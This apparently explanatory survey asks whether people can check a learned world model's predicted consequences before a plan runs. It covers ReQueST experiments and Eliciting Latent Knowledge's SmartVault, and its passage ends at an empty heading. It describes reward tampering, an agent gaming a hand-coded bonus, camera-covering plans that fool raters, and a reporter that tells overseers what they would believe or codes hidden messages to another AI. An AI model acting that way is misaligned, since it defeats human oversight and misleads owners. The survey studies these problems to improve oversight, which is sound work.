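# Human Inspection of Predicted Consequences in Model-Based Planning

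## Planning with a learned model, and what a person could check

Model-based planning means predicting what each option would lead to and choosing the one with the best predicted result. Control engineers have worked this way since the 1950s, mostly with equations of motion they wrote themselves. Recent AI systems instead use a neural network, called a world model, that learns from recorded experience what tends to follow a given sequence of actions in a given situation. The planner is the procedure that compares candidate action sequences by their predicted results and picks one.

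A system that predicts the results of its actions before it acts can, at least in principle, show those predictions to people. An overseer, meaning a person who reviews a plan or its predicted results and can reject the plan, might then stop a bad plan before it runs. Whether this succeeds depends on how the planner, the world model and the display work together.

### The planning loop

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) breaks the loop into steps that most planners of this kind share. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns the current observation (the sensor readings) into an internal description of the situation. The planner proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the situation after the first action, uses that prediction to predict the situation after the second, and continues to the end of the sequence. This chain of predicted situations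 is called a rollout, and its number of steps is the horizon. A scoring function gives each predicted situation a number, and the planner adds up the numbers and searches for a sequence with a better total. The system then carries out the first action of the best sequence, or the first few, takes a new observation and starts again.

As a formula:

$$(a_1^*,\dots,a_H^*)=\arg\max_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\ \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(\hat s_t),\qquad \hat s_0=\mathrm{enc}(o),\quad \hat s_t=f(\hat s_{t-1},a_t)$$

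Here $o$ is the observation, $\mathrm{enc}$ the encoder, $f$ the world model, $H$ the horizon and $r$ the predicted reward. A hat marks an estimated or predicted quantity. LeCun writes the same thing with costs to minimise, and adds a learned estimate of the costs that fall after the rollout ends.

Suppose a delivery robot is taking a parcel to a room across an office lobby and plans four steps ahead. Its designers set the reward at −1 for each step until the parcel arrives, +10 for the arrival, and −20 times the predicted chance of bumping into a person. The model predicts a 30% chance of a bump in the middle of the lobby.

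| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross the lobby now | −1 | −1 − 6 = −7 | −1 + 10 = 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Take the back corridor | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 + 10 = 9 | 6 |
| Wait two steps, then cross | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 |

The planner picks the back corridor. Waiting scores badly only because the parcel would arrive at step five, just past the horizon; with a horizon of five, the same plan would score 5. The lobby's low score depends on a single predicted number, the chance $p$ of a bump. Its total is $7 - 20p$, so it beats the corridor when $p$ is below 0.05. If the training data contained few lunchtimes and the model puts $p$ at 0.04, the robot drives into the lunch crowd, and an overseer who checked the rollout beforehand would have seen nothing alarming.

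Suppose someone has locked a door in the back corridor, but the rollout has the robot passing through it at step three. After step two, the camera detects the closed door, the planner runs again, and the robot does something else. Replanning is meant to correct such errors, but it also means that an overseer who approved a four-step plan may have approved only its first step.

A model-free policy maps the observation directly to an action, without planning. LeCun calls this "Mode-1" and writes it as $a = A(s)$. He also describes running a planner many times, training a policy to reproduce its choices, and later running the policy alone. The resulting agent may behave much like the planner, but it computes no rollout when it acts. Somebody could still run the world model separately and show an overseer what it predicts for the chosen action, but that prediction would have played no part in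 choosing the action.

### Reading a prediction made of numbers

An overseer can watch a world model's predictions when they are camera images, but many models predict latent states instead. A latent state is an internal list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a model uses to represent a situation. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, a tutorial for roboticists, explain that latent states are appealing because images are full of lighting, texture and background that are irrelevant to the task, and a model that predicts images has to account for all of it. The drawback is that nobody can read the prediction from the raw numbers.

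A decoder is a network that turns a latent state into something a person can look at, usually an image. *DREAMSTEER* (2026), a method for steering robots with latent predictions, decodes its rollouts "for interpretability". In one example, the decoded frames show a light going on or off as the robot toggles the switch. But a decoder is itself trained, so it can show a plausible wall where the latent state carries no information about one, and it can leave out something the latent state does carry. The decoding gap is the difference between what the latent state carries and what the decoder shows.

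A probe is a small predictor that researchers fit to a network's internal numbers to test whether those numbers encode a given fact. For the delivery robot, they could collect a few thousand latent states from past runs, label each one "door open" or "door locked", fit a simple classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. If the classifier does much better than chance, the latent states contain information about whether the door is locked, though the planner's score may not depend on it.

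Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, found a related limit. They tried to correct wrong predictions in three world models by editing the models' internal numbers, and two of their ten fitted methods used a probe to calculate the edit. Across three test environments, those two methods gained less than one percentage point, or lost points, in 16 of 18 comparisons. Copying in the numbers that the model computes from the real observation gained between 0.5 and 15 points. Yao and colleagues attribute the poor results to the fitted corrections, which had the wrong size or direction or did not carry over to new situations, so the models may well use the information that the probes read. Still, reading a fact from a model's internal numbers seems quite different from being able to control its prediction.

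An auxiliary prediction head is an extra output that developers train to predict one named quantity, such as the chance of a collision. A probe leaves the finished model unchanged, whereas training a head can also shape the latent state by pushing the model to keep the relevant information. *DreamGuard* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the actions. Its world model first learns how a run develops under proposed actions, and a second training stage then penalises it for misjudging immediate hazards and the risk of the run so far. *DreamGuard* argues for this design on the grounds that reconstructing raw observations is resource-intensive and does not directly settle whether an action is safe. An overseer can read a head's output at a glance, but the output covers only the quantity that developers chose in advance.

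### Why predictions get worse with distance

Training a world model normally starts with predicting the next state from a real observation and an action. In a rollout, the model receives a real observation only at the first step. From the second step on, its input is its own previous output, which contains small errors of a kind that real inputs don't have.

If the model misplaces the robot by 1 cm at each step, and each step also multiplies the existing error by a factor $L$, the error after $n$ steps is $1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}$ centimetres. With $L = 1$, the error is 5 cm after five steps and 20 cm after twenty. With $L = 1.2$, it is about 7 cm after five steps and 187 cm after twenty. With $L = 0.8$, it never exceeds 5 cm. How fast the error grows therefore depends on what is being predicted. Following a wall reduces a robot's existing errors, but moving through a crowd does not.

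*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper arguing for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, gives a bound that depends on how often the model is wrong, regardless of the size of its errors. If a plan provably meets a safety requirement inside the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, then the plan meets the requirement in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. For $\epsilon = 0.02$, that is 90% over five steps and 51% over 33. These are lower bounds, and many errors are harmless, but a proof about a long plan can guarantee much less in reality than it does inside the model.

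Measurements also show the drift. In one combination that Yao and colleagues tested, a model called STORM on the video game CoinRun, the predicted terrain was 72.2% accurate at the start of measurement and 61.3% accurate eight steps later. When they replaced the model's internal numbers with those computed from the real observation, accuracy rose to 96.4% at the start but fell to 70.0% eight steps later. The model evidently makes new errors at later steps, in addition to those already present at the start.

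Developers can train a model on its own outputs to make it more robust. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, did this with world models for simulated robot-arm tasks. They measured how far ahead a target could be before a five-step rollout no longer ranked an expert's actions above at least 90% of random ones. For their most consistent model, training over five steps instead of one raised this limit from five steps to ten. Training over as many as twenty steps did not raise it further, and neither did using a predictor 81 times larger. The tasks took 16 to 53 steps.

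Model error explains only part of that limit. Alrasheed and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and kept the five-step rollout. The planner then succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps ahead and 41% of the time when it was twenty steps ahead, compared with 40% at twenty steps using the learned model. The planner scored plans by how close they came to the target, and five steps into a twenty-step task, good and bad plans can be about equally close. Rolling out as far as the goal raised success on distant goals to 47%, against 30% for short rollouts with replanning, even though errors accumulate over the longer rollout.

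A short rollout is more accurate, but it doesn't show the overseer any harm that comes after its last step. With a horizon of two, the locked door never appears. A long rollout covers more, but its later steps are less reliable. A model can also skip the intermediate steps. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares step-by-step prediction with a "direct" mode that judges the risk at a chosen distance in a single prediction. The direct mode never feeds the model its own predictions, but it gives the overseer only a verdict, with no predicted steps to check it against.

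### Who holds the hope, and in what form

In LeCun's 2022 design, a hard-wired part of the cost scores every predicted state, and he wants it immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University, adds "guardrail" costs that apply to predicted states along the rollout. AMI Labs, the company he helped found, promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails" and are "controllable and safe". No person inspects the predictions in this scheme. People write the guardrails beforehand, which have to work on abstract representations that deliberately leave out detail. Someone who wants a cost for "too close to a person" must first extract that fact from the representation, which again requires a probe or an auxiliary head.

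Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model, or the relevant parts of it, "should be auditable or monitorable at run time", and that ideally it should be interpretable. They mainly have in mind an audit of the model, with a mathematical verifier checking the plans. On their scale of world models, which runs from 0 to 5, a trained black-box simulator is at Level 1 and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at Level 3. On their similar scale for safety requirements, which runs from 0 to 7, a pool of human judges relying on their intuitions is at Level 1, which is roughly where an overseer watching a rollout belongs. They also concede that interpretability and accuracy may conflict where the model has to predict human behaviour.

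Robotics papers come closest to describing a person who checks predictions on a screen. *FLEX-WAM* (2026) presents a robot model that predicts camera images fast enough to run alongside the robot, and proposes using those images as an "early warning for human intervention" during training. In the figure accompanying this claim, the model, trained on a small dataset, predicts a box that is absent from the real camera feed beside it. This is a fair illustration of early warning, though it relies on the person having the real image to compare with the prediction.

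Evidence on whether predictions make agents safer is mixed, even when software does the checking. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* gave world-model predictions increasing control over what language-model agents could do, but safety did not rise steadily as that control increased. The strictest use of predictions sometimes protected well, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and it could reduce task completion and require considerable extra computation.

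### Four questions for any display of predictions

A person who reviews predicted consequences can stop a bad plan only if the answer to each of these is yes:

1. Is the prediction right?
2. Does the display show what the model predicts?
3. Can a person judge it?
4. Did the displayed plan determine the action?

An overseer usually can't tell in the moment whether the model's prediction is right. Past runs help, because someone can compare the prediction with what happened. A success rate that comes from the model alone does not help. *FLEX-WAM* reports 80% success on a set of board puzzles, but it states that a plan counts as a success when its *predicted* final board matches the goal, and it leaves running the plans on the real system for later. A prediction can also be right about the observation and still leave a person badly wrong about the actual state of the world. If someone has tampered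 with the camera, an accurate forecast of its image will look reassuring.

The display question covers cases where the decoded picture differs from the latent state the planner uses. If a robot's latent state encodes "door locked" but the decoder shows an open door, the planner and the overseer are working from different predictions. Developers can look for such cases by training a probe to read the same fact from the latent state and comparing its output with the picture. The question also covers models that offer nothing to decode, such as value-equivalent models, which are trained only to predict rewards and values correctly.

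A prediction may be correct and faithfully displayed but still be no use to the person checking it. It may be too long, or the danger may be in a detail that only an expert would recognise. Predictions may also come too quickly to check. The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* mentions a robot model, DreamZero, that produces about seven predictions per second. That is slower than conventional robot controllers, which run at around fifty per second, but too fast for a person to approve each prediction.

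Replanning can make a robot's actions differ from the displayed plan, and in some designs the displayed plan has no effect on the actions at all. Zhang and colleagues describe robot policies that learn to predict future video only as a training aid, to help the network learn how scenes develop. Developers can then remove the video branch before deploying the robot. If they leave it attached, it will produce a convincing video of the robot's next moves, but the robot would make the same moves without it. The most direct way to test whether a prediction affects the action is to alter the prediction and see whether the action changes. According to The Decoder, a survey of about a hundred papers on robot models that couple prediction with action found no metric for whether the predicted future and the executed movement are causally consistent.

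## ReQueST: people rating imagined behaviour

In ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), people watch video predicted by a world model and rate what they see. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, designed it for tasks where learning by trial and error would be dangerous. An agent learning this way has to drive off a cliff, probably many times, before it avoids cliffs. With ReQueST, the fall happens only in the world model, and a person watching the video marks it as unsafe.

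The person does all of this before the agent starts work. Once the agent is running, a reward model, a network trained to predict the person's ratings, scores every plan in the person's place. ReQueST therefore tests whether people can judge predicted consequences well enough to teach a planner what to avoid. Some of the results are also relevant to whether people could catch a bad plan that is about to run, though ReQueST doesn't test this.

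### The algorithm

1. Record behaviour in the real environment and train a world model on the recordings.
2. Search the world model for an imagined trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) whose rating would be informative.
3. Decode the trajectory into a clip that a person can watch, and ask the person to rate each step.
4. Train the reward model on all the ratings so far.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the clips satisfy the person, then deploy a planner that predicts with the world model and scores with the reward model.

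The search in step 2 solves

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory, $J$ measures how informative its rating would be, $p$ is the probability that the world model assigns to it, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. With a low $\lambda$, the search can produce trajectories that could hardly occur. With a high one, the clips are realistic but may be dull.

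Reddy and colleagues used four versions of $J$. Leike and Reddy's 2019 post on DeepMind's site, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, shows a clip for each from Car Racing, a simple top-down video game.

| Objective | What the search looks for | The Car Racing clip | What an overseer can learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise reward | Highest total predicted reward | Drives down the road and takes a turn | What the agent would aim for, including any mistake in its scoring |
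| Minimise reward | Lowest total predicted reward | Leaves the road as fast as possible | What the reward model counts as worst |
| Maximise uncertainty | Most disagreement among four reward models with different random starting weights | Drives to the edge of the road and slows down | Where the ratings so far leave the boundary unclear |
| Maximise novelty | Greatest distance from clips with ratings | Stands still | Behaviour that nobody has rated yet |

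The reward-maximising clip comes closest to previewing a plan. In Car Racing, the planner maximises the same predicted reward over the same 50 steps, so the clip shows roughly what the agent would try to do from that starting point.

A 2D navigation task shows how such a preview can catch an error. The agent has to reach a goal area and avoid a trap. The first demonstrations had neutral points at the lower left and good points further up and to the right, inside the goal, and the reward model extrapolated that going even further was good. The reward-maximising queries therefore landed in the far corner, past the goal. After the rater labelled that corner neutral, the queries moved into the goal. The final reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap, whereas agents that learned by earlier methods failed 75% of the time. But Reddy and colleagues wrote the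 dynamics of this task by hand, and each query was a single jump to any point on the map, so the result doesn't depend on accurate learned predictions.

The 2019 raters were also simulated. They labelled steps as good, unsafe or neutral by consulting the true reward function, so the results don't show whether a person could have understood the clips. In Car Racing, the search did produce incomprehensible clips, even at high values of $\lambda$. Reddy and colleagues fixed this by starting each clip from a real image and allowing only the states that the world model predicted to follow.

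### The experiment with human raters

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. Their agent moves around a simulated arena with a first-person view and tries to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. An episode lasts up to 900 steps, about 15 seconds.

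The arena comes in two versions. One has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, two red blocks stand near the apples, and the distance between them sets the reward the environment sends the agent. An agent that pushes the blocks apart gives itself a high reward without eating anything. Rahtz and colleagues included this version as a model of tampering and counted any contact with the blocks as unsafe.

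Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere and avoid the hazard. They produced 15,000 recordings, about 10 million frames, for the world model. Rating took only ten hours, over two rounds. For each 50-step clip of predicted video, a contractor drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve was supposed to rise as an apple got closer and drop straight to the minimum when the agent came too close to the edge or a block. The first round had 500 clips of random behaviour, and the second had 200 clips of behaviour that maximised or minimised predicted reward.

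The finished agent plans by generating 128 random action sequences of 100 steps. It carries out the first 50 steps of the best one and then plans again. As with DreamZero, a person could not approve each plan in time, because 50 steps are less than a second of play and the contractors needed nearly a minute on average to rate a clip of that length.

The comparison was with R2D2, a standard model-free algorithm that learned from the true rewards.

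| Cliff-edge arena | Apples eaten, of 3 | Falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer than R2D2 |
| R2D2 | 3 | Over 900 before it learned to stop, at best |
| Random movement | 1 | In about half of test episodes |

All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while recording. In the arena with blocks, R2D2 mostly pushed the blocks apart. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, though it touched the blocks in the smaller arenas.

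These results are good, but R2D2 is a weak baseline for safety because it can learn about a cliff only by falling. Comparing against an agent that imitated the contractors' recordings would have been a better test of how much the ratings add. Rahtz and colleagues discuss imitation but didn't run that comparison. They tried replacing the sketches with good, unsafe and neutral labels, and that agent could barely eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the simpler labels carried very little information about the task.

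The predicted video had obvious defects. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and in long rollouts the scene sometimes became a jumble of colours. When no block was visible in the first frame, the world model drew blocks in arbitrary places, so Rahtz and colleagues started the agent facing the blocks. More training data helped, but a model trained on 100,000 recordings still had some of these faults.

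They also considered running the finished agent inside the learned simulator to check that it behaves safely before releasing it, which is the use closest to the original hope. They concluded that their world models weren't good enough, since the video would have to stay coherent for a whole episode and closely match the real environment. Instead, they chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the actual arena, and acknowledge that this wouldn't work for a real-world task.

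Looking at rollouts was more useful after something had gone wrong. In one case, an agent had an apple in view but turned around and left. Rahtz and colleagues went through the rollouts the planner had rejected and found that some did lead to the apple, but the reward model hadn't responded to it.

### Shared images and visible hazards

In the 2022 system the planner scores the same kind of predicted image that the contractors rated. For each step of a plan,

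$$l_t=M(l_{t-1},a_t),\qquad \hat o_t=F(l_t),\qquad \hat r_t=R(\hat o_t)$$

where $M$ is the world model, $l_t$ the latent state, $F$ the decoder and $\hat o_t$ the predicted image, which is all that the reward model $R$ sees. If the latent state contains something that the decoder leaves out, it can't affect the score of that frame. This closes the decoding gap as far as scoring is concerned.

Errors in the predicted video also mislead both the person and the planner. When an apple flickers out of the video, the contractor's curve and the predicted reward both drop. If the world model leaves out a red block, the contractor sees clear floor and cannot tell from the clip that anything is missing, and the planner scores a path across that floor as safe.

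No experiment has compared a reward model that reads images with one that reads latent states in an otherwise identical system. The 2019 Car Racing agent used latent states and still beat its baselines, so good performance probably doesn't require the reward model to read the same images that people see. Using the same images matters more for oversight, because otherwise an overseer can't be sure that the score reflects what the clip shows.

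Visible hazards seem to matter much more. The red blocks are meant to represent tampering, but the contractors didn't have to work out that moving them would corrupt the reward, because their instructions told them to mark down any approach to a red block. Rahtz and colleagues say they assume that people can recognise unsafe states, or at least the states around them. They think this is reasonable for current tasks but perhaps too strong for future AI systems, which might tamper in ways that people can't recognise.

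The hazards were also visible well in advance. When Rahtz and colleagues repeated the procedure without any recordings of falls or contact with blocks, the agent's safety didn't change significantly. That makes sense if the ratings mainly taught it to stay away from the edge, which is visible long before the fall. The researchers contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where only a small difference separates holding the cup safely from breaking it. The agent's plans may also have helped, because each is a turn followed by forward movement, so the camera faces whatever the agent is about to reach. A plan to walk backwards off the edge would look safe in first-person video until quite late.

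Contractors had to give a neutral 0 to video too blurry to follow, the same score as for a blank wall and far better than the −10 for an edge. Even with careful rating, a plan could therefore look harmless because its predicted video was too blurry, and a planner that searched harder than this one would be more likely to find such plans.

The other is a bonus that Rahtz and colleagues programmed by hand. Because the ratings reward being near an apple, an agent could do well by standing beside one forever. To prevent this, they added 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when the agent eats the apple. The agent found that it could also trigger the bonus by repeatedly approaching an apple and turning sharply away. Correct ratings of every frame would still have produced the pattern that earns the bonus. The reward-maximising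 clips were optimised without the bonus, so they weren't designed to reveal the trick.

### Steering the simulator by hand

A follow-up, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, July 2026), returned to Car Racing with real users and replaced the automatic search with a person. The user drives the car inside the learned simulator with the arrow keys and deliberately includes some bad driving. Ten episodes of about 30 seconds each were enough. In the researchers' own version of ReQueST, the search took over three minutes of computing for every 50-step clip.

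The user then compares pairs of 20-step clips and says whether each is safe. If exactly one is safe, it wins automatically. If both are safe, the user picks the better one or calls them equal. The reward model learns from these answers through a standard formula for preferences,

$$P(\text{first clip wins})=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. When safety decides the comparison, the target probability is 1, which the formula approaches only as the gap between the rewards grows without limit. When both clips are safe and the first is better, the target is 0.75, which needs a gap of just $\ln 3\approx 1.1$. The user's reason for a choice, which Kazantzidis and colleagues call a justification, thus determines how strongly the model separates the clips.

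With 500 comparisons, which took a user about 66 minutes, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain preferences, as intended. It slowed down for bends and covered less of the track than the version with plain preferences and an "equal" option. In a harder game with potholes and other cars, changing the weights shifted the car's priorities, sometimes with side effects. For example, giving collisions with other cars less weight also made the car hit more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them.

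Letting a person choose the behaviour has drawbacks for inspection. The user's clips were more varied than ReQueST's by Kazantzidis and colleagues' measure, but they missed a few regions that ReQueST covered. The researchers suggest that these are rare situations that the agent needn't prioritise. That may be true for lap performance, but safety problems often occur in rare situations. The user also no longer sees the clips that the reward model scores highest, which exposed the model's mistake about the far corner in the 2019 method. Kazantzidis and colleagues note that the two methods could be combined.

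Their reward model reads latent and memory states, while the user sees decoded video, so the decoding gap applies here too. They didn't measure whether it caused errors. The car still drove well when they changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with safe and green with unsafe. A user could have rated every clip correctly without noticing this.

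The most useful evidence on whether people can judge these predictions comes from a second person who judged the same 600 comparisons. Both people skipped 172 of them because of visual artefacts in the predicted video, ambiguous driving and other reasons. When both answered, they disagreed on only 6 of 293 comparisons where safety was at stake, and on 22 of 97 between two safe clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues also corrupted answers on purpose. The method still worked well with errors about which safe clip was better, but it broke down when more than about 15% of the safety answers were wrong.

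People felt unable to judge more than a quarter of all clips, but were very consistent on the rest. Skipping unclear clips is harmless when collecting training data, because people can rate other clips instead. An overseer reviewing a plan before it runs would have to decide what to do when a clip is unclear.

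## The SmartVault: a tampered camera and an accurate prediction

The red blocks in ReQueST's arena stood for tampering, but anyone could see them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a thought experiment in which the predicted video shows no sign of the tampering. The prediction is accurate, the display reproduces it faithfully, and the system carries out the plan that people approved, but they still lose their diamond.

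### The vault and its planner

The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond, with a camera and many sensors and actuators. The owners can watch the camera, but they don't know how to operate the actuators against a skilled robber, so they leave that to an AI system. Much like ReQueST, the system uses a learned predictor to forecast the camera footage for many possible action sequences, then carries out the one whose footage should get the best rating from people.

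The owners can follow some action sequences, such as closing a door on a robber, but many are far too complicated. Under this design, they only need to recognise a good result when they see one.

Suppose one action sequence puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a picture of the diamond on its pedestal, while a robber steals the real one. The predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond. Another sequence swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, and the predicted footage is again accurate. The raters approve both, as would anyone who had only the footage. If protecting the diamond is difficult, one of these plans may well get the best rating. Searching through more plans makes this more likely. This is an example of a Goodhart effect, in which a measure becomes less accurate once something selects for high scores on it.

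A better predictor wouldn't help, because this one isn't making a mistake.

### Scoring the picture or the room

The image that a camera produces depends on the room and on the camera:

$$o = g(s, c)$$

Here the world state includes $s$, the state of the room, and $c$, the condition of the camera. The observation $o$ is the camera's image. When the camera works, $o$ changes if the diamond leaves. With the screen up, $o$ is the same for every $s$. A planner that scores the predicted $o$ therefore gives the theft the same score as a night with no theft, whereas a planner that scored the predicted $s$ would reject the plan.

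This distinction is older than the SmartVault. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They argued that an agent built to maximise reward would use the box because it receives its reward through its observations. Agents built to reach a goal or predict well would also use it, but an agent built to gain knowledge would not. Christiano and colleagues also list "generalizable environment goals", the earlier problem of defining rewards that depend on the environment and not on observations of it, as closely related to theirs.

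Scoring the room is easy in a hand-written simulator, because the programmers know which variable holds the diamond's position. A learned predictor has a latent state, and nobody knows which of its numbers hold the position, or whether any do. A better decoder doesn't help, because even a perfect one would reproduce the tampered camera's image, which shows the diamond on its pedestal.

### Two reporters that fit the same training data

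Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which reads the latent state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter resembles an auxiliary prediction head, but it takes any question instead of predicting one quantity fixed in advance. They call the problem of getting it to answer honestly eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

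The training data has to come from cases where people are sure of the answer. For instance, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that people can work out everything that happened from the footage and its actions. It might sometimes try to tamper with the camera, but clumsily enough for anyone to notice. The hope is that a reporter trained on these cases will also answer correctly when people can't tell what happened.

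Two different reporters would do perfectly on this data. The direct translator finds the predictor's estimate of where the diamond is and converts it into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the point with the diamond and outputs "in the vault" or "out of the country". The human simulator uses only the predicted footage and the action sequence to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

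Because people wrote the training answers, the human simulator is in a sense a model of how those answers were produced. If people made any mistakes, it would fit the data better than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside, because even without them the two reporters score equally, and nobody knows which one training would produce.

For a worked example, suppose the predictor's latent state gives a probability of 0.98 that a certain plan covers the camera and loses the diamond, and 0.02 that the camera keeps working and the diamond stays. The footage is the same either way. A person who sees the footage can make nothing of the action sequence, and believes beforehand that one plan in a hundred involves tampering. By Bayes' rule, that person's probability of tampering after watching is

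$$P(\text{tampering}\mid\text{video})=\frac{1\times 0.01}{1\times 0.01+1\times 0.99}=0.01$$

The footage is equally likely with and without tampering, so watching it does not change the probability of tampering. The human simulator gives a probability of 0.99 that the diamond is in the vault, and the direct translator gives 0.02.

A small visible clue would close only part of this difference. If the footage had a flicker that was 50 times more likely with tampering than without it, the probability the person assigns to tampering would rise to about 34%. The flicker would have to be 4,851 times more likely with tampering to raise that probability to 98%.

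If the search maximises the reported probability that the diamond is safe, the choice of reporter also changes which plan the vault carries out. Suppose the alternative is to lock the doors. The predictor predicts that this keeps the diamond safe 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a robbery in full view of a working camera.

| Plan | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock the doors | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89 |
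| Cover the camera | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The two reporters give nearly the same answers about the doors, so an owner who tested them on such plans would have no reason to suspect either.

### Three fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that training produces a human simulator. One such world, however unlikely, is enough to reject the proposal, because they want a method that still works when AI systems are much more capable than people.

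*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* avoids relying on the obvious remedy of adding cameras, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every camera, and because the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. Sending someone to look is no safer in the worst case, where the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.

The owners could also hold back some sensors, so that the predictor never has to predict their readings. The people who write the training answers would see those readings and so would catch some tampering that the main camera misses. A follow-up post from the Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, gives a counterexample in which a more thorough human simulator estimates the readings of all the sensors, including the hidden ones, and outputs what a person who saw them all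 would conclude. This needn't take much more computation, and the model might infer where the hidden sensors are from what it knows of the owners' past actions.

Another suggestion is to investigate afterwards and distrust any vault where a short series of steps exposes something wrong. But an AI that designs the investigation could use it to fake evidence of tampering, so a short series is evidence of earlier tampering only if it is shorter than tampering from scratch. In the post's example, tampering for $10N+100$ steps takes $N$ steps to undo. A 200-step job therefore takes 10 steps to expose, while a 3,100-step job takes 300, which is longer than the 200-step job took to carry out, so the vault with more tampering would look cleaner.

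The second fix rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's latent state. This is meant to favour the direct translator, which can tell apart two situations that produce the same footage, over the human simulator, which must answer the same way in both. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews 197 proposals from a contest in early 2022, gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the latent state as a source of random numbers to pick among answers a person would find believable. In the example above, it would answer "gone" for about one plan in a hundred with this footage, whether or not the plan involved tampering, so its answers would vary as required while it let through about 99% of the tampering plans.

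Many contestants tried to repair this by rewarding answers that help another AI with some task, since random answers are useless for that. But the reporter could then use its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, to send the other AI whatever it needs in code. The Center considered this counterexample harder to construct and gave prizes to proposals that only this kind could defeat.

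Penalising the reporter's complexity should favour the direct translator over the human simulator, but only while the predictor is small enough. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. The dictionary grows with the predictor, and the model of people doesn't. With made-up numbers, suppose the human simulator takes 10 million parameters, and the translator takes one for every thousand in the predictor. The translator is simpler until the predictor reaches 10 billion parameters, and more complex after that.

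Penalising the reporter's computing time has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising. The translator can reuse the predictor's work, whereas the human simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for each question. The penalty fails if reproducing a person's reasoning about the training cases takes little computing time. But they couldn't rule out that, with a well-chosen set of difficult cases, honesty would be the strategy that takes the least.

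### Looking for the normal reason

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a different approach that doesn't need a dictionary. It starts from a set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. Researchers would try to explain, in terms of the predictor's own computation, why it predicts a diamond in these cases. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new plan, they would ask whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted image.

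If a robber swaps in a fake diamond between two frames, the predicted footage is unchanged, but the normal explanation for it no longer applies. The image looks steady because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. An overseer would get an alarm without having to know what had happened. More generally, for an output $f$ and a new input $x^*$, the method measures how much of the difference $f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$ the normal reasons account for, where $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average on the trusted set.

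Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "explanation" for a neural network. The Center was working on one, but thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible even with a definition.

The same post suggests small test problems that are close to model-based planning. In one, a robot moves around a grid containing rocks and a diamond on a pressure plate, with two cameras watching. After 200 steps, a robber tries to push the diamond off the grid. A model learns to predict the camera colours and the weight on the plate from the robot's actions. The task is to tell whether the readings look right because the diamond stayed put or because something of the same colour and weight replaced it. The Center expected simple training to solve these problems, since there is little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn in such a small world.

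### Experiments on tampered measurements

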